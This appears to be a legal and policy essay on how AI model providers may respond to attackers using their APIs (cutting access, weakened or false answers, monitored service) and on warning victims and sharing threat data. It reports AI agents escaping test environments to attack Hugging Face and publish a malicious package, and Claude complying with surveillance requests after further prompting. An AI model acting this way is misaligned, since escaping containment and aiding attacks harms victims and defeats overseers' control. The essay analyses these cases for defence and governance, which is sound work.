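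An attacker who opened an account has agreed to the provider's terms, which normally disclose abuse monitoring, so the provider can also rely on consent. Someone using a stolen key has not agreed to those terms, but the provider can still rely on the exceptions for parties to a communication and for protecting its property. The thief would also struggle to claim a user's rights, because the U.S. Code defines a "user" of a communication service as someone the provider has authorised.

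Whether a provider may keep the attacker's traffic depends mostly on what it has promised. The Stored Communications Act, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bans unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts conduct that the service authorises, so the provider can read its own logs. If it promised a customer zero data retention and secretly kept the logs, it would probably breach the contract, and regulators could treat the promise as deceptive.

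The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. For monitoring attackers, the most likely basis is the provider's "legitimate interests", which the regulation's preamble says can include network security. The provider must still show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. It also can't simply rely on its customer's instructions, as it often does when it answers API requests, because it is monitoring for its own purposes.

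The logs can contain victims' personal data as well as the attacker's. If an agent is copying patient records from a clinic, for example, those records may pass through the API. A provider can easily justify keeping a session for 30 days to investigate an attack. Monitored service would be harder to justify, because the provider lets more patients' records arrive when it could have stopped them. No European court seems to have ruled on this.

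### May it tell the police or the victim?

The Stored Communications Act also limits what a service may voluntarily disclose, and lawyers mostly expect it to cover model providers. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and answers both count as protected "contents". She notes that a federal agent relied on the Act when seeking a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, though she acknowledges the agent may have copied a standard form. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers on a conference panel also thought the Act probably applies, but warned that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

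Part of the Act protects data held by a processing service only if the service isn't allowed to access the contents for any purpose besides processing. In 2024, a California appeals court held that the Act didn't cover Snap and Meta, because both could use messages for their own business. The case, summarised in Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, concerned a murder defendant who wanted the dead man's messages, and it went on to the state's supreme court. A model provider that may use conversations for training or safety research could be in a similar position. It would then be freer to warn victims, but its customers would have less privacy.

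If the Act does apply, the rules depend on what the provider discloses and to whom. The text on the legal website FindLaw comes down to this:

| Information | To police or another government body | To a victim or another private party |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | With consent, to protect the provider itself, in a life-threatening emergency, or if the provider came across evidence of a crime inadvertently | With consent, or to protect the provider itself |
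| Account records, such as names and network addresses | With consent, to protect the provider itself, or in a life-threatening emergency | Allowed |

A provider can give an intruder's network address to the victim company more easily than to the FBI. It can give the intruder's prompts more easily to the FBI, though the prompts are often what the victim company needs most.

The emergency exception requires a good-faith belief that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Ransomware spreading through a hospital would probably qualify, and an agent altering the current in home electric-vehicle chargers might, but the theft of a customer database normally wouldn't. The exception permits disclosure only to a government body, which would then have to pass the warning on.

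The exception for evidence of a crime doesn't require an emergency, but the provider must have obtained the contents "inadvertently". A classifier built to find cyberattacks doesn't find them inadvertently. A court might accept that the provider was only trying to keep its service free of abuse, but relying on that argument is risky.

The Act lets either the sender or the addressee of a message consent to its disclosure. If the model provider is the addressee of every prompt, it could give that consent itself. This follows from the argument that the provider is a party, but judges may be reluctant to accept it because it would let any AI company publish its customers' conversations without breaking the Act.

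The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government, even when other laws would otherwise forbid it, and protects them from lawsuits if they follow its rules. The address of a command-and-control server is an indicator, even if the provider found it in a prompt. Before sharing, the provider must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. For example, it could tell a clinic which server is collecting the clinic's files, but the law wouldn't support sending the clinic a month of somebody's conversations. As the law firm Hunton explains, the law also gives some protection to companies that monitor systems for threats and take defensive measures.

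The sharing law could expire within days. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until the end of January, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A second extension, signed in February 2026, was backdated to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). A third keeps the law in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't accept a long-term renewal without a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

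If the 2015 law lapses again, sharing won't become illegal, but providers will have to rely on the older exceptions and may face lawsuits that the law would have blocked. A provider can prepare by putting consent to such disclosures in its terms, which helps when the attacker is the account holder. It's less clear that the owner of a stolen key can consent to the disclosure of the thief's messages.

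European law limits what companies can disclose to the police. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company may report a possible crime to the authorities in individual cases. But in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company can't generally treat helping the police as a legitimate interest of its own. So a provider can probably report a particular intrusion, but it would need another legal basis to routinely send suspicious conversations to the police.

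### When does it become an agent of the state?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't bind a company that searches its own logs for its own reasons, and the company can give the police what it finds if statutes allow it. But if the company searches on the government's behalf, courts treat it as a government agent and usually require a warrant. Without one, prosecutors may be unable to use the evidence.

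To decide whether a company acted privately, the federal appeals court that covers California considers whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own purposes. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo had investigated users involved in child sexual exploitation in the Philippines and had been in contact with federal agents. The court still found that Yahoo had acted privately, because it had its own business reasons for removing such users.

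Most of what model providers do should pass this test. A provider is protecting its own service when it finds an intruder, studies the logs, bans the account and reports it. But monitored service can easily fail the test. Suppose the provider is about to revoke a key and an FBI agent asks it to leave the key active for five more days and forward every new conversation. The provider no longer has its own reason to continue and is now collecting evidence because the government wants it. Both sides should get a warrant or other court order before going on.

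It may also matter whether a person at the company has read the conversation. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images to known child abuse material, but nobody at Google had opened the files. The same appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to look at them. Other courts have disagreed. A model provider that forwards conversations flagged only by a classifier would raise a similar but stronger problem, because a classifier assesses new text rather than matching known files.

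Courts haven't yet settled whether people have a constitutional right to privacy in their prompts. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they get someone's phone location from a technology company. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that this counted as a search even though the user had shared the data with the company. Best Lawyers notes that a chat log isn't location data, and finds better support for protecting prompts in *United States v. Warshak*, a 2010 appeals decision that requires a warrant for stored email. The Perkins Coie panel also thought prompts should be protected, but warned that users of AI agents could have a weaker claim if several companies can see the data.

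A thief using a stolen key probably has little claim to privacy in the traffic, but the key's owner has a much stronger one. Collecting the thief's requests without the owner's can be hard, as in the case of the hacktivist who mixed a campaign's requests with those of the keys' owners.

### May it keep serving a known attacker?

American courts have been reluctant to hold companies responsible for what their customers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by ISIS in Istanbul sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the attack by letting ISIS use their sites. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2023), aiding and abetting under the antiterrorism law in question requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies knew that ISIS supporters used their sites, but treated those supporters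 like other users. Akerman, another law firm, notes that the Court also found that the complaint identified no duty to remove customers caught using a service for illegal ends.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further for copyright in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, record companies sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for illegal sharing, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

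The Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Writing for seven justices, Clarence Thomas held that a provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service with no other substantial use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it isn't enough.

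A provider could cite *Cox* to defend monitored service, on the grounds that it doesn't encourage attacks and its model has many lawful uses. But the decision concerns copyright, and three differences make it a weak defense. Cox usually couldn't tell which person in a household or coffee shop had shared a song, while a model provider can read the intruder's instructions. Cox carried data that other people had written, while the model writes the commands used in the attack. A provider of monitored service also chooses particular attackers and keeps them connected in order to study them, which Cox didn't do with infringers.

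The last difference also matters under *Taamneh*, where the families lost partly because they couldn't show that ISIS had received any special treatment. A provider that normally bans intruders but exempts one in order to watch it has given that intruder special treatment.

In *Cox*, Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but not the reasoning. Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting, which let a court infer intent when someone goes ahead knowing that harm is practically certain. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone, even if they don't want that to happen. She explained that such claims require the defendant to have specific knowledge. Mexico lost a case against American gunmakers in 2025 partly because it accused them of supplying criminals in general, without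 identifying particular illegal sales.

A provider watching an intruder could identify each theft to the minute, but it wants the attack to fail in the end, and *Taamneh* describes aiding and abetting as helping a wrong to succeed. The parties would probably dispute whether that long-term aim excuses helping with a particular break-in. No American court seems to have decided this for a model provider. Until one does, a provider that knowingly keeps writing an intruder's commands is in a much worse legal position than one that missed the intruder among millions of customers.

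A victim who sued for negligence would have to show that the provider owed a duty of care, acted unreasonably, and caused the loss, but not that it meant to help the attacker. People don't usually have a duty to protect strangers from criminals, but they can have one when their own conduct adds to the danger. The harm must also be foreseeable, which a provider could hardly deny if its investigators were watching the intruder prepare it. NIST's older guide similarly warned organisations that they could be liable if they knowingly let a break-in continue. The provider's best defences may be that the attacker would have succeeded anyway, and that many courts don't award damages in negligence for purely financial losses.

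States have begun to bring claims like these against AI companies. Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, filed in June 2026, includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land (2026). It mainly concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including self-harm.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a test environment. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

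Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). California alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about safety, and that this amounted to a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

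The court hasn't ruled, and the case is about a company's own agents, not a customer who uses its model to attack someone. A provider whose customer carried out an attack could blame the customer, which OpenAI can't do here. But parts of the theory would also apply to that provider. If it watched the attack, it can't claim that the attack was unforeseeable. If it also tells the public that it bans attackers as soon as it finds them, the claim about misleading people would apply fairly well.

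European Union law gives less protection to companies that know about illegal activity. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users is protected from liability only if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or acts quickly to remove it once it finds out. It isn't clear that an ordinary model API counts as storage, but a provider that knowingly kept serving an attacker would be unwise to rely on that protection.

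Sanctions can forbid monitored service altogether. American companies generally may not provide services to people and organisations on the Treasury's sanctions list, which includes Russia's military intelligence agency and Iran's intelligence ministry. The US government has tied the Russian agency to APT28, the group behind PROMPTSTEAL, and the Iranian ministry to MuddyWater. A provider can be civilly liable even if it doesn't know who the customer is, and deliberately continuing the service after identifying the customer could be a crime. Visibly switching the customer to a weaker model wouldn't help, because that is still a service. The Treasury can license exceptions, so a provider that wants to keep serving a sanctioned group to monitor it should have the government's written permission.

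### May it send false or disabling commands?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting a program, code or command. Nearly any computer connected to the internet is protected, including many outside the United States. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

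If the provider returns an error or an empty reply to PROMPTSTEAL, the provider transmits no command. A command that only prints a line of text causes no damage, and neither does one that displays a warning, unless the warning interrupts something important. A command that deletes the malware is much riskier, because the definition of damage has no exception for malicious programs and the provider would be impairing one on purpose.

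Only a computer's owner, or someone acting for the owner, can authorise changes to it. A request from the attacker's malware does not count as authorisation, even though it comes from the owner's computer. Most owners would want the malware removed, but they probably would not want a stranger experimenting on their computers. The penalty also rises with scale. Intentional damage to ten or more protected computers within a year carries up to ten years in prison, so a disabling command sent to 500 infected machines would far exceed the threshold. A prosecutor might well decline to charge a company if the clean-up worked, but if the command shut down a hospital's software, the hospital could sue for its losses.

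The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies take defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's with written consent, but it doesn't cover measures that destroy or substantially harm a system whose owner hasn't agreed. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement, but the US government still obtained a court order before it sent stop commands to computers infected with the Coreflood malware.

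The same Act also bans accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information from it. It makes no exception for criminals' computers, so a provider that hides tracking code in an answer could be breaking the Act even if the code runs only on the attacker's machine.

Other countries have similar laws. PROMPTSTEAL's known victims were in Ukraine, so a provider that sent a disabling command to their machines would have to consider Ukrainian law, and possibly the law of every other country where the malware was running.

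Serving weaker answers is much safer, as long as the provider doesn't sabotage them. The provider doesn't intend the damage if a less capable model makes a mistake that crashes a victim's server, but it may have committed an offence if it planted the mistake to cause the crash. Honest customers who secretly receive weakened or false answers could complain that the provider misled them about what they were buying, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against deceptive business practices.

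A provider that keeps serving an intruder while monitoring them may also violate the ban on damaging commands. If the intruder's agent asks for commands to encrypt a company's files, and the provider knowingly lets its model write them, the intruder clearly causes the damage, but a prosecutor could argue that the provider knowingly transmitted the commands too. The provider would answer that it never intended the damage, but given Sotomayor's example of the gun, it might not want to rely on that defense before a jury. The provider should at least refuse to write any command that would destroy or encrypt data.

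### Must it act or report?

Neither American nor European law has a general rule requiring model providers to report every attack they find. In the United States, it is a federal crime to conceal a serious crime one knows about, but staying silent does not by itself count as concealment. A provider that deleted its logs to hide an attack would therefore face more legal risk than one that didn't report the attack to the FBI.

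The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including large-scale misuse, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" could cover an attack by a customer. An attack in which an agent shuts down a power company would qualify fairly easily. The theft of patient records might also qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right, but this is much less certain.

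A voluntary code of practice that many large providers have signed adds reporting deadlines. Signatories make a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within ten for a death. These deadlines give a provider time to investigate, but not to watch a dangerous intruder for weeks without telling anyone. The duty to report falls on the company that developed the model, not on a platform like Hugging Face that only runs another company's model.

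The Digital Services Act has an older and broader reporting duty. It covers hosting services, which store information at their users' request. If a hosting service learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, it must promptly tell the police or courts of the country concerned. A stateless API doesn't fit the definition of hosting well, and abuse logs don't either, because the provider keeps those for itself. The storage features that SesameOp used to relay its messages fit much better. A provider could therefore have to report a threat it found in a customer's stored files but not the same threat in an ordinary prompt, though the sensible course is to report both.

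California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers very few customer attacks. Misuse generally counts only if it causes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack on that scale counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

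The campaign by GTG-1002 probably wouldn't have qualified, because people approved its main steps and nothing suggests damage on that scale. The thefts by the ShinyHunters affiliates probably don't qualify either. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but also focuses on severe harm. A provider could therefore see an intruder steal from dozens of companies without having to tell either state.

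### The four responses compared

The table assumes that the provider has strong evidence of an attack and that no court order or sanctions licence applies.

| Question | Cutting access | Weaker answers | False answers | Monitored service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May it read and keep the traffic? | Yes, for as long as it needs to investigate | Yes | Yes | Probably in the US; harder to justify in the EU as more victims' data arrives |
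| May it tell police or victims? | Yes, within the exceptions | Same | Same | Same, though a long delay would look bad if a victim sued |
| Could it become an agent of the state? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes, if police ask for the deception | Yes, if police ask it to continue |
| Could it be liable for the attack? | Little risk after the cut-off | Some, if the answers still help the attacker | Little if the answers stop the attack, more if they cause damage | The greatest risk, and undecided for model providers |
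| Could it break the ban on damaging computers? | No | Only if it plants the faults deliberately | Yes, with a disabling command; unlikely with a harmless one | Possibly, if it knowingly supplies destructive commands |
| Do sanctions allow it? | Yes | No, if the attacker is on the list | Doubtful, because it may still be a service | No, if the attacker is on the list |
| Must it report? | Only the most serious incidents | Same | Same | Same, and the deadlines run while it watches |

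## Warning victims and sharing what was learned

Whichever response a provider chooses, it ends up knowing things that other people need. Banning an intruder doesn't close the backdoors on the victim's network, and the victim may not know they exist. If the provider served weak or false answers, the victim's investigators may find traces of commands that make no sense until somebody explains them. If it kept serving the intruder in order to watch, it may know the next target before the break-in. A warning can accompany any of the four responses, and four groups of people might need one:

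| Audience | What they can do | What they need | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack's victim | Remove the intruder and change stolen passwords | Times, affected systems and accounts, the attacker's servers | Other victims' data |
| The owner of a stolen key | Replace the key and find out how the thief got it | Which key, and when the misuse began | The data stolen in the attack |
| Governments and other providers | Reach victims, seize servers, ban related accounts | Identifiers to search for, and how sure the provider is | Customers who aren't involved |
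| The public | Search their own systems and judge the provider | Indicators, dates, and what the provider did | Detection rules still in use, and the names of people who may be innocent |

### Finding out whom to warn

When an agent works inside a company's network, the company's name usually appears in the session. Deciding who else to tell can be harder. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who broke into a software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. The provider should call the software company first because it has the customers' contact details. But a company facing an extortion demand may want to delay telling them, and stolen login tokens work until they expire or someone cancels them. If the intruder has taken working logins, the provider should also contact any customers it can identify, preferably the same day.

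Before calling anyone, the provider should confirm the break-in from the output of the agent's commands, because an agent's own summary can be wrong.

Malware like PROMPTSTEAL may leave the model provider with network addresses but no names. An internet service provider can often match an address to a subscriber if it also gets the exact time the address was used. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) lists internet service providers and computer emergency response teams among the possible recipients of a warning. In the PROMPTSTEAL case, Hugging Face could have sent any addresses it had to CERT-UA, the Ukrainian team that investigated the attacks.

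### Getting someone to act

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to warnings comes from *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver et al., 2020), a randomised experiment on 4,754 German websites. The sites used Google Analytics without a privacy setting that a German court had ruled necessary. The researchers varied the medium (email or letter), the sender (a private citizen, a computer science group or a university law group) and the message (a privacy problem, a breach of the law, or a breach that could bring a fine). Of the owners who received a warning, 56.6% fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of those who did not.

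The results ranged from 33.9% for an email about privacy from the computer scientists to 76.3% for a letter from the law group that presented the setting as a legal duty. The two notices differed in medium, sender and message, so it's unclear which difference mattered most. By mistake, all the law group's reminder letters also mentioned fines.

A hospital with an intruder in its network has a stronger reason to act than a shop with the wrong privacy setting, but it has much less time. An attacker can take over a cloud environment in three hours, so a letter would arrive too late. The provider has to phone, and there is little evidence on how well that works. Maass and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that included phone calls, but it sent only 364 messages across ten groups. For their own study, they collected contact details by hand, which took an average of 75 seconds per site.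 At that rate, finding contacts for GTG-1002's roughly 30 targets would take less than 40 minutes, although German law made their search easier by requiring most sites to publish contact details.

A victim who gets a call from an AI company about a break-in may suspect a scam. In several earlier studies, recipients suspected that warnings were scams, and some contacted the sender to check before doing anything. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), another experiment, gave recipients a link to a tool that tested whether their system was still vulnerable. A model provider can't offer such a test for an intrusion it sees only through the API, but it can give the victim details to check, such as the minute the intruder logged in and the account they used. It can also ask a national response team to vouch for the warning, though studies disagree about how much the sender matters.

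Owners of stolen keys are easier to help, because the provider can do the most urgent part itself. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including OpenAI's. They sent 9,746 emails to the organisations responsible, and 58% bounced. They still got a message through to 71% of the sites, partly by looking up addresses by hand for financial, medical and government organisations. They then checked whether the keys were still visible and whether they still worked:

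| | Before the emails | After 14 days | After 172 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures still on websites | 1,405 | 706 | 1,019 |
| Keys that still worked | 1,175 | 865 | 660 |

After the warnings, half the exposures disappeared within two weeks. Without warnings, only about 10% had disappeared in the first month, though that figure comes from earlier records rather than a control group. Many owners deleted the key from the page but didn't revoke it, so anyone who had copied it could keep using it. After nearly six months, 56% of the keys still worked, and the number of visible exposures had risen again, probably because developers had accidentally republished some of them.

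A model provider can revoke the key and then tell the owner why, using the account's contact details. It shouldn't assume that an owner who doesn't reply has ignored the message. A national energy company and a school-safety service never answered Demir and colleagues, but both revoked their keys.

### Warnings the attacker can read

If an intruder is in a company's network, they may read any warning emailed to the company. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. The French-speaking hacktivist stole a mailbox of 15,000 messages. A provider should therefore phone, or write to an address outside the affected systems, and put as little as possible in the first message. Demir and colleagues included only the first part of each key in their emails, in case the wrong person read them.

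Just after a provider cuts off an attacker's access, it has little reason to delay calling the victims. The risk of alerting the attacker is smallest then, because the attacker already knows that something has happened.

Even when the law allows a warning, it can also expose a customer's data. The hacktivist sent requests with the same keys the owners used for their own work, so a provider that handed over everything sent with a key could give a victim another company's private documents. The victim rarely needs the conversation itself. A message such as "Someone logged in as this administrator at 14:10 from this address" is more useful than 300 pages of an agent's output and reveals much less.

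### What providers tell one another

The fake dating apps that Anthropic found in April 2026 show how little of an operation one provider may see. A studio in China ran more than 20 apps and advertised their users as human. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people to at least 25,000 real people. The studio also hired gig workers to make video calls and appear on social media so that the apps seemed authentic, and a small model from another company suggested replies for these workers. An image-editing model produced profile pictures.

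Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange showed how the studio deceived its users or made money from them. The company behind the image model presumably saw even less, perhaps only requests for portraits. An intruder who splits a break-in across several models could likewise leave each provider with a part that looks innocent.

Anthropic told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models. It gave Apple and Google the identities of the apps' publishers and explained how the apps evaded review, partly with a feature that switched on only while a reviewer was looking. It also published web domains, a network address and the names of apps. Anthropic doesn't say what the other companies did with the information, or whether anybody told the 25,000 users.

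Sharing information can also help providers find attackers who use more than one service. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had returned to OpenAI's models after an earlier ban. Anthropic investigated and found an account using Claude to write batches of 50 political posts that were made to look like spontaneous public opinion.

But sharing doesn't always keep an operator out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The company worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and later changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

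The best-known formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The forum's *Privacy Notice* says the shared material may occasionally include online identifiers, information about prompts and answers, and the times of suspected misuse.

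Members could therefore use the channel to share details of an attacker. But the Forum hasn't published how often they do this, how quickly, or how many bans have followed. The channel may also be too slow for an attack in progress. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats real-time response as a separate activity, and lists preparing response plans "in advance" among the permitted uses. Hugging Face, which served PROMPTSTEAL's requests, isn't a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that develop frontier models.

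The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or penalties, and that sharing information shouldn't trigger a duty to report to regulators. The first point is plausible, but the second deserves more suspicion because the Forum's members are among the companies that would have to report. It makes sense to keep early warnings between companies separate from formal reports, but companies shouldn't use that separation to avoid telling a regulator about an attack when the law requires it.

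A shared list can spread mistakes as well. Suppose one member wrongly lists the owner of a stolen key as an attacker, and the other five ban the owner automatically. An innocent business then loses access to six companies' services. A provider should tell the others how sure it is that the owner is an attacker and whether it thinks the key was stolen. The others should check their own logs before banning anyone.

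### What public reports can prove

Critics faulted Anthropic's November 2025 report on the group GTG-1002 for publishing no indicators of compromise, the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that defenders search for in their records. File fingerprints might not have helped much, because the group mostly used open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. But the group also ran its own servers, and without those servers' addresses, a company that feared it was a target had nothing to search for.

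Anthropic published indicators for many of the cases in its September 2026 report. Security experts largely applauded the report, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). Martin contrasts the report's indicators and detailed analysis with OpenAI's similar reporting, but notes that Anthropic gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

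Indicators let outsiders check part of what a provider reports. If a hotel's Wi-Fi supplier finds one of the Russian group's addresses in its logs, that supports Anthropic's account of the break-in. Microsoft had also described the group's method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi two months earlier. But neither the address nor Microsoft's report can confirm how much of the work Claude did, because that evidence is in Anthropic's logs. News coverage adds little independent evidence. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, takes its details of the break-ins from Anthropic.

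Anthropic discloses some of its own failures, which makes the rest of its reporting more credible. In one surveillance case, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions without any safeguard interrupting it.

Outsiders still can't tell how quickly Anthropic acted. It writes that it "detected signs of coordinated inauthentic behavior on September 11, 2025" in a network of about 70 fake news sites, which published almost identical articles within three minutes that day. If Anthropic noticed the articles that day, it took at least 11 weeks to stop the operation, because the report covers only activity it disrupted from December onwards. If it found them later, while looking through old posts, there may have been no delay.

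The reports also don't reveal how much harm attackers did between detection and the ban, or how many innocent customers Anthropic blocked by mistake while investigating. Anthropic doesn't mention deliberately giving attackers false answers or leaving a known attacker's account open in these cases, but outsiders can't rule out either.

A provider could answer most of these questions by publishing, for each case, the date it first had strong evidence, the date it last answered the attacker, the number of known break-ins between those dates, and the response it chose. If a date would expose a detection method or a police operation, an independent auditor could check the records and publish yearly totals instead.

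### How soon to publish

Reporting an incident quickly can lead other companies to find problems of their own. Alspach (2026) writes in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic found three incidents, including one in which a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. These incidents happened during the companies' own tests, but a report of an attack by a customer could prompt the same kind of search.

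If a provider publishes its findings late, other companies may have already deleted the logs they would need to search. Anthropic observed the dating apps' network address in April 2026 and published it on 10 September. By then, a company that deletes its logs after a month, as OpenAI normally does, could no longer check whether that address had contacted it in April, unless it had received a private warning in time.

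Publishing also has drawbacks. Attackers learn which servers and tools defenders have found. If they rebuild their malware, as the Russian group did, a published file fingerprint might soon stop detecting new infections, though victims could still use it to find old ones. Police may need time to seize a server before publication alerts its owner, who could wipe it. If a provider explains exactly which pattern set off its classifier, attackers can avoid that pattern.

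These reasons justify holding back particular details, but not keeping everything secret for months. The provider should warn victims and key owners within hours, and tell other providers and response teams as soon as it has identifiers they can use. It can publish the attackers' addresses once it has closed the accounts, and explain its detection methods later or not at all.

Providers should treat names differently from the other information they share. In its cases of possible biological misuse, Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries, because it wasn't accusing them of intending harm and naming them could have put them in danger. Victims should normally decide for themselves whether to be named. These concerns don't apply to the address of a server that is still collecting stolen files. If the police ask the provider to keep that address secret, the provider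 should agree on an end date with them, because publishing the address may be the only way to warn some of the victims.
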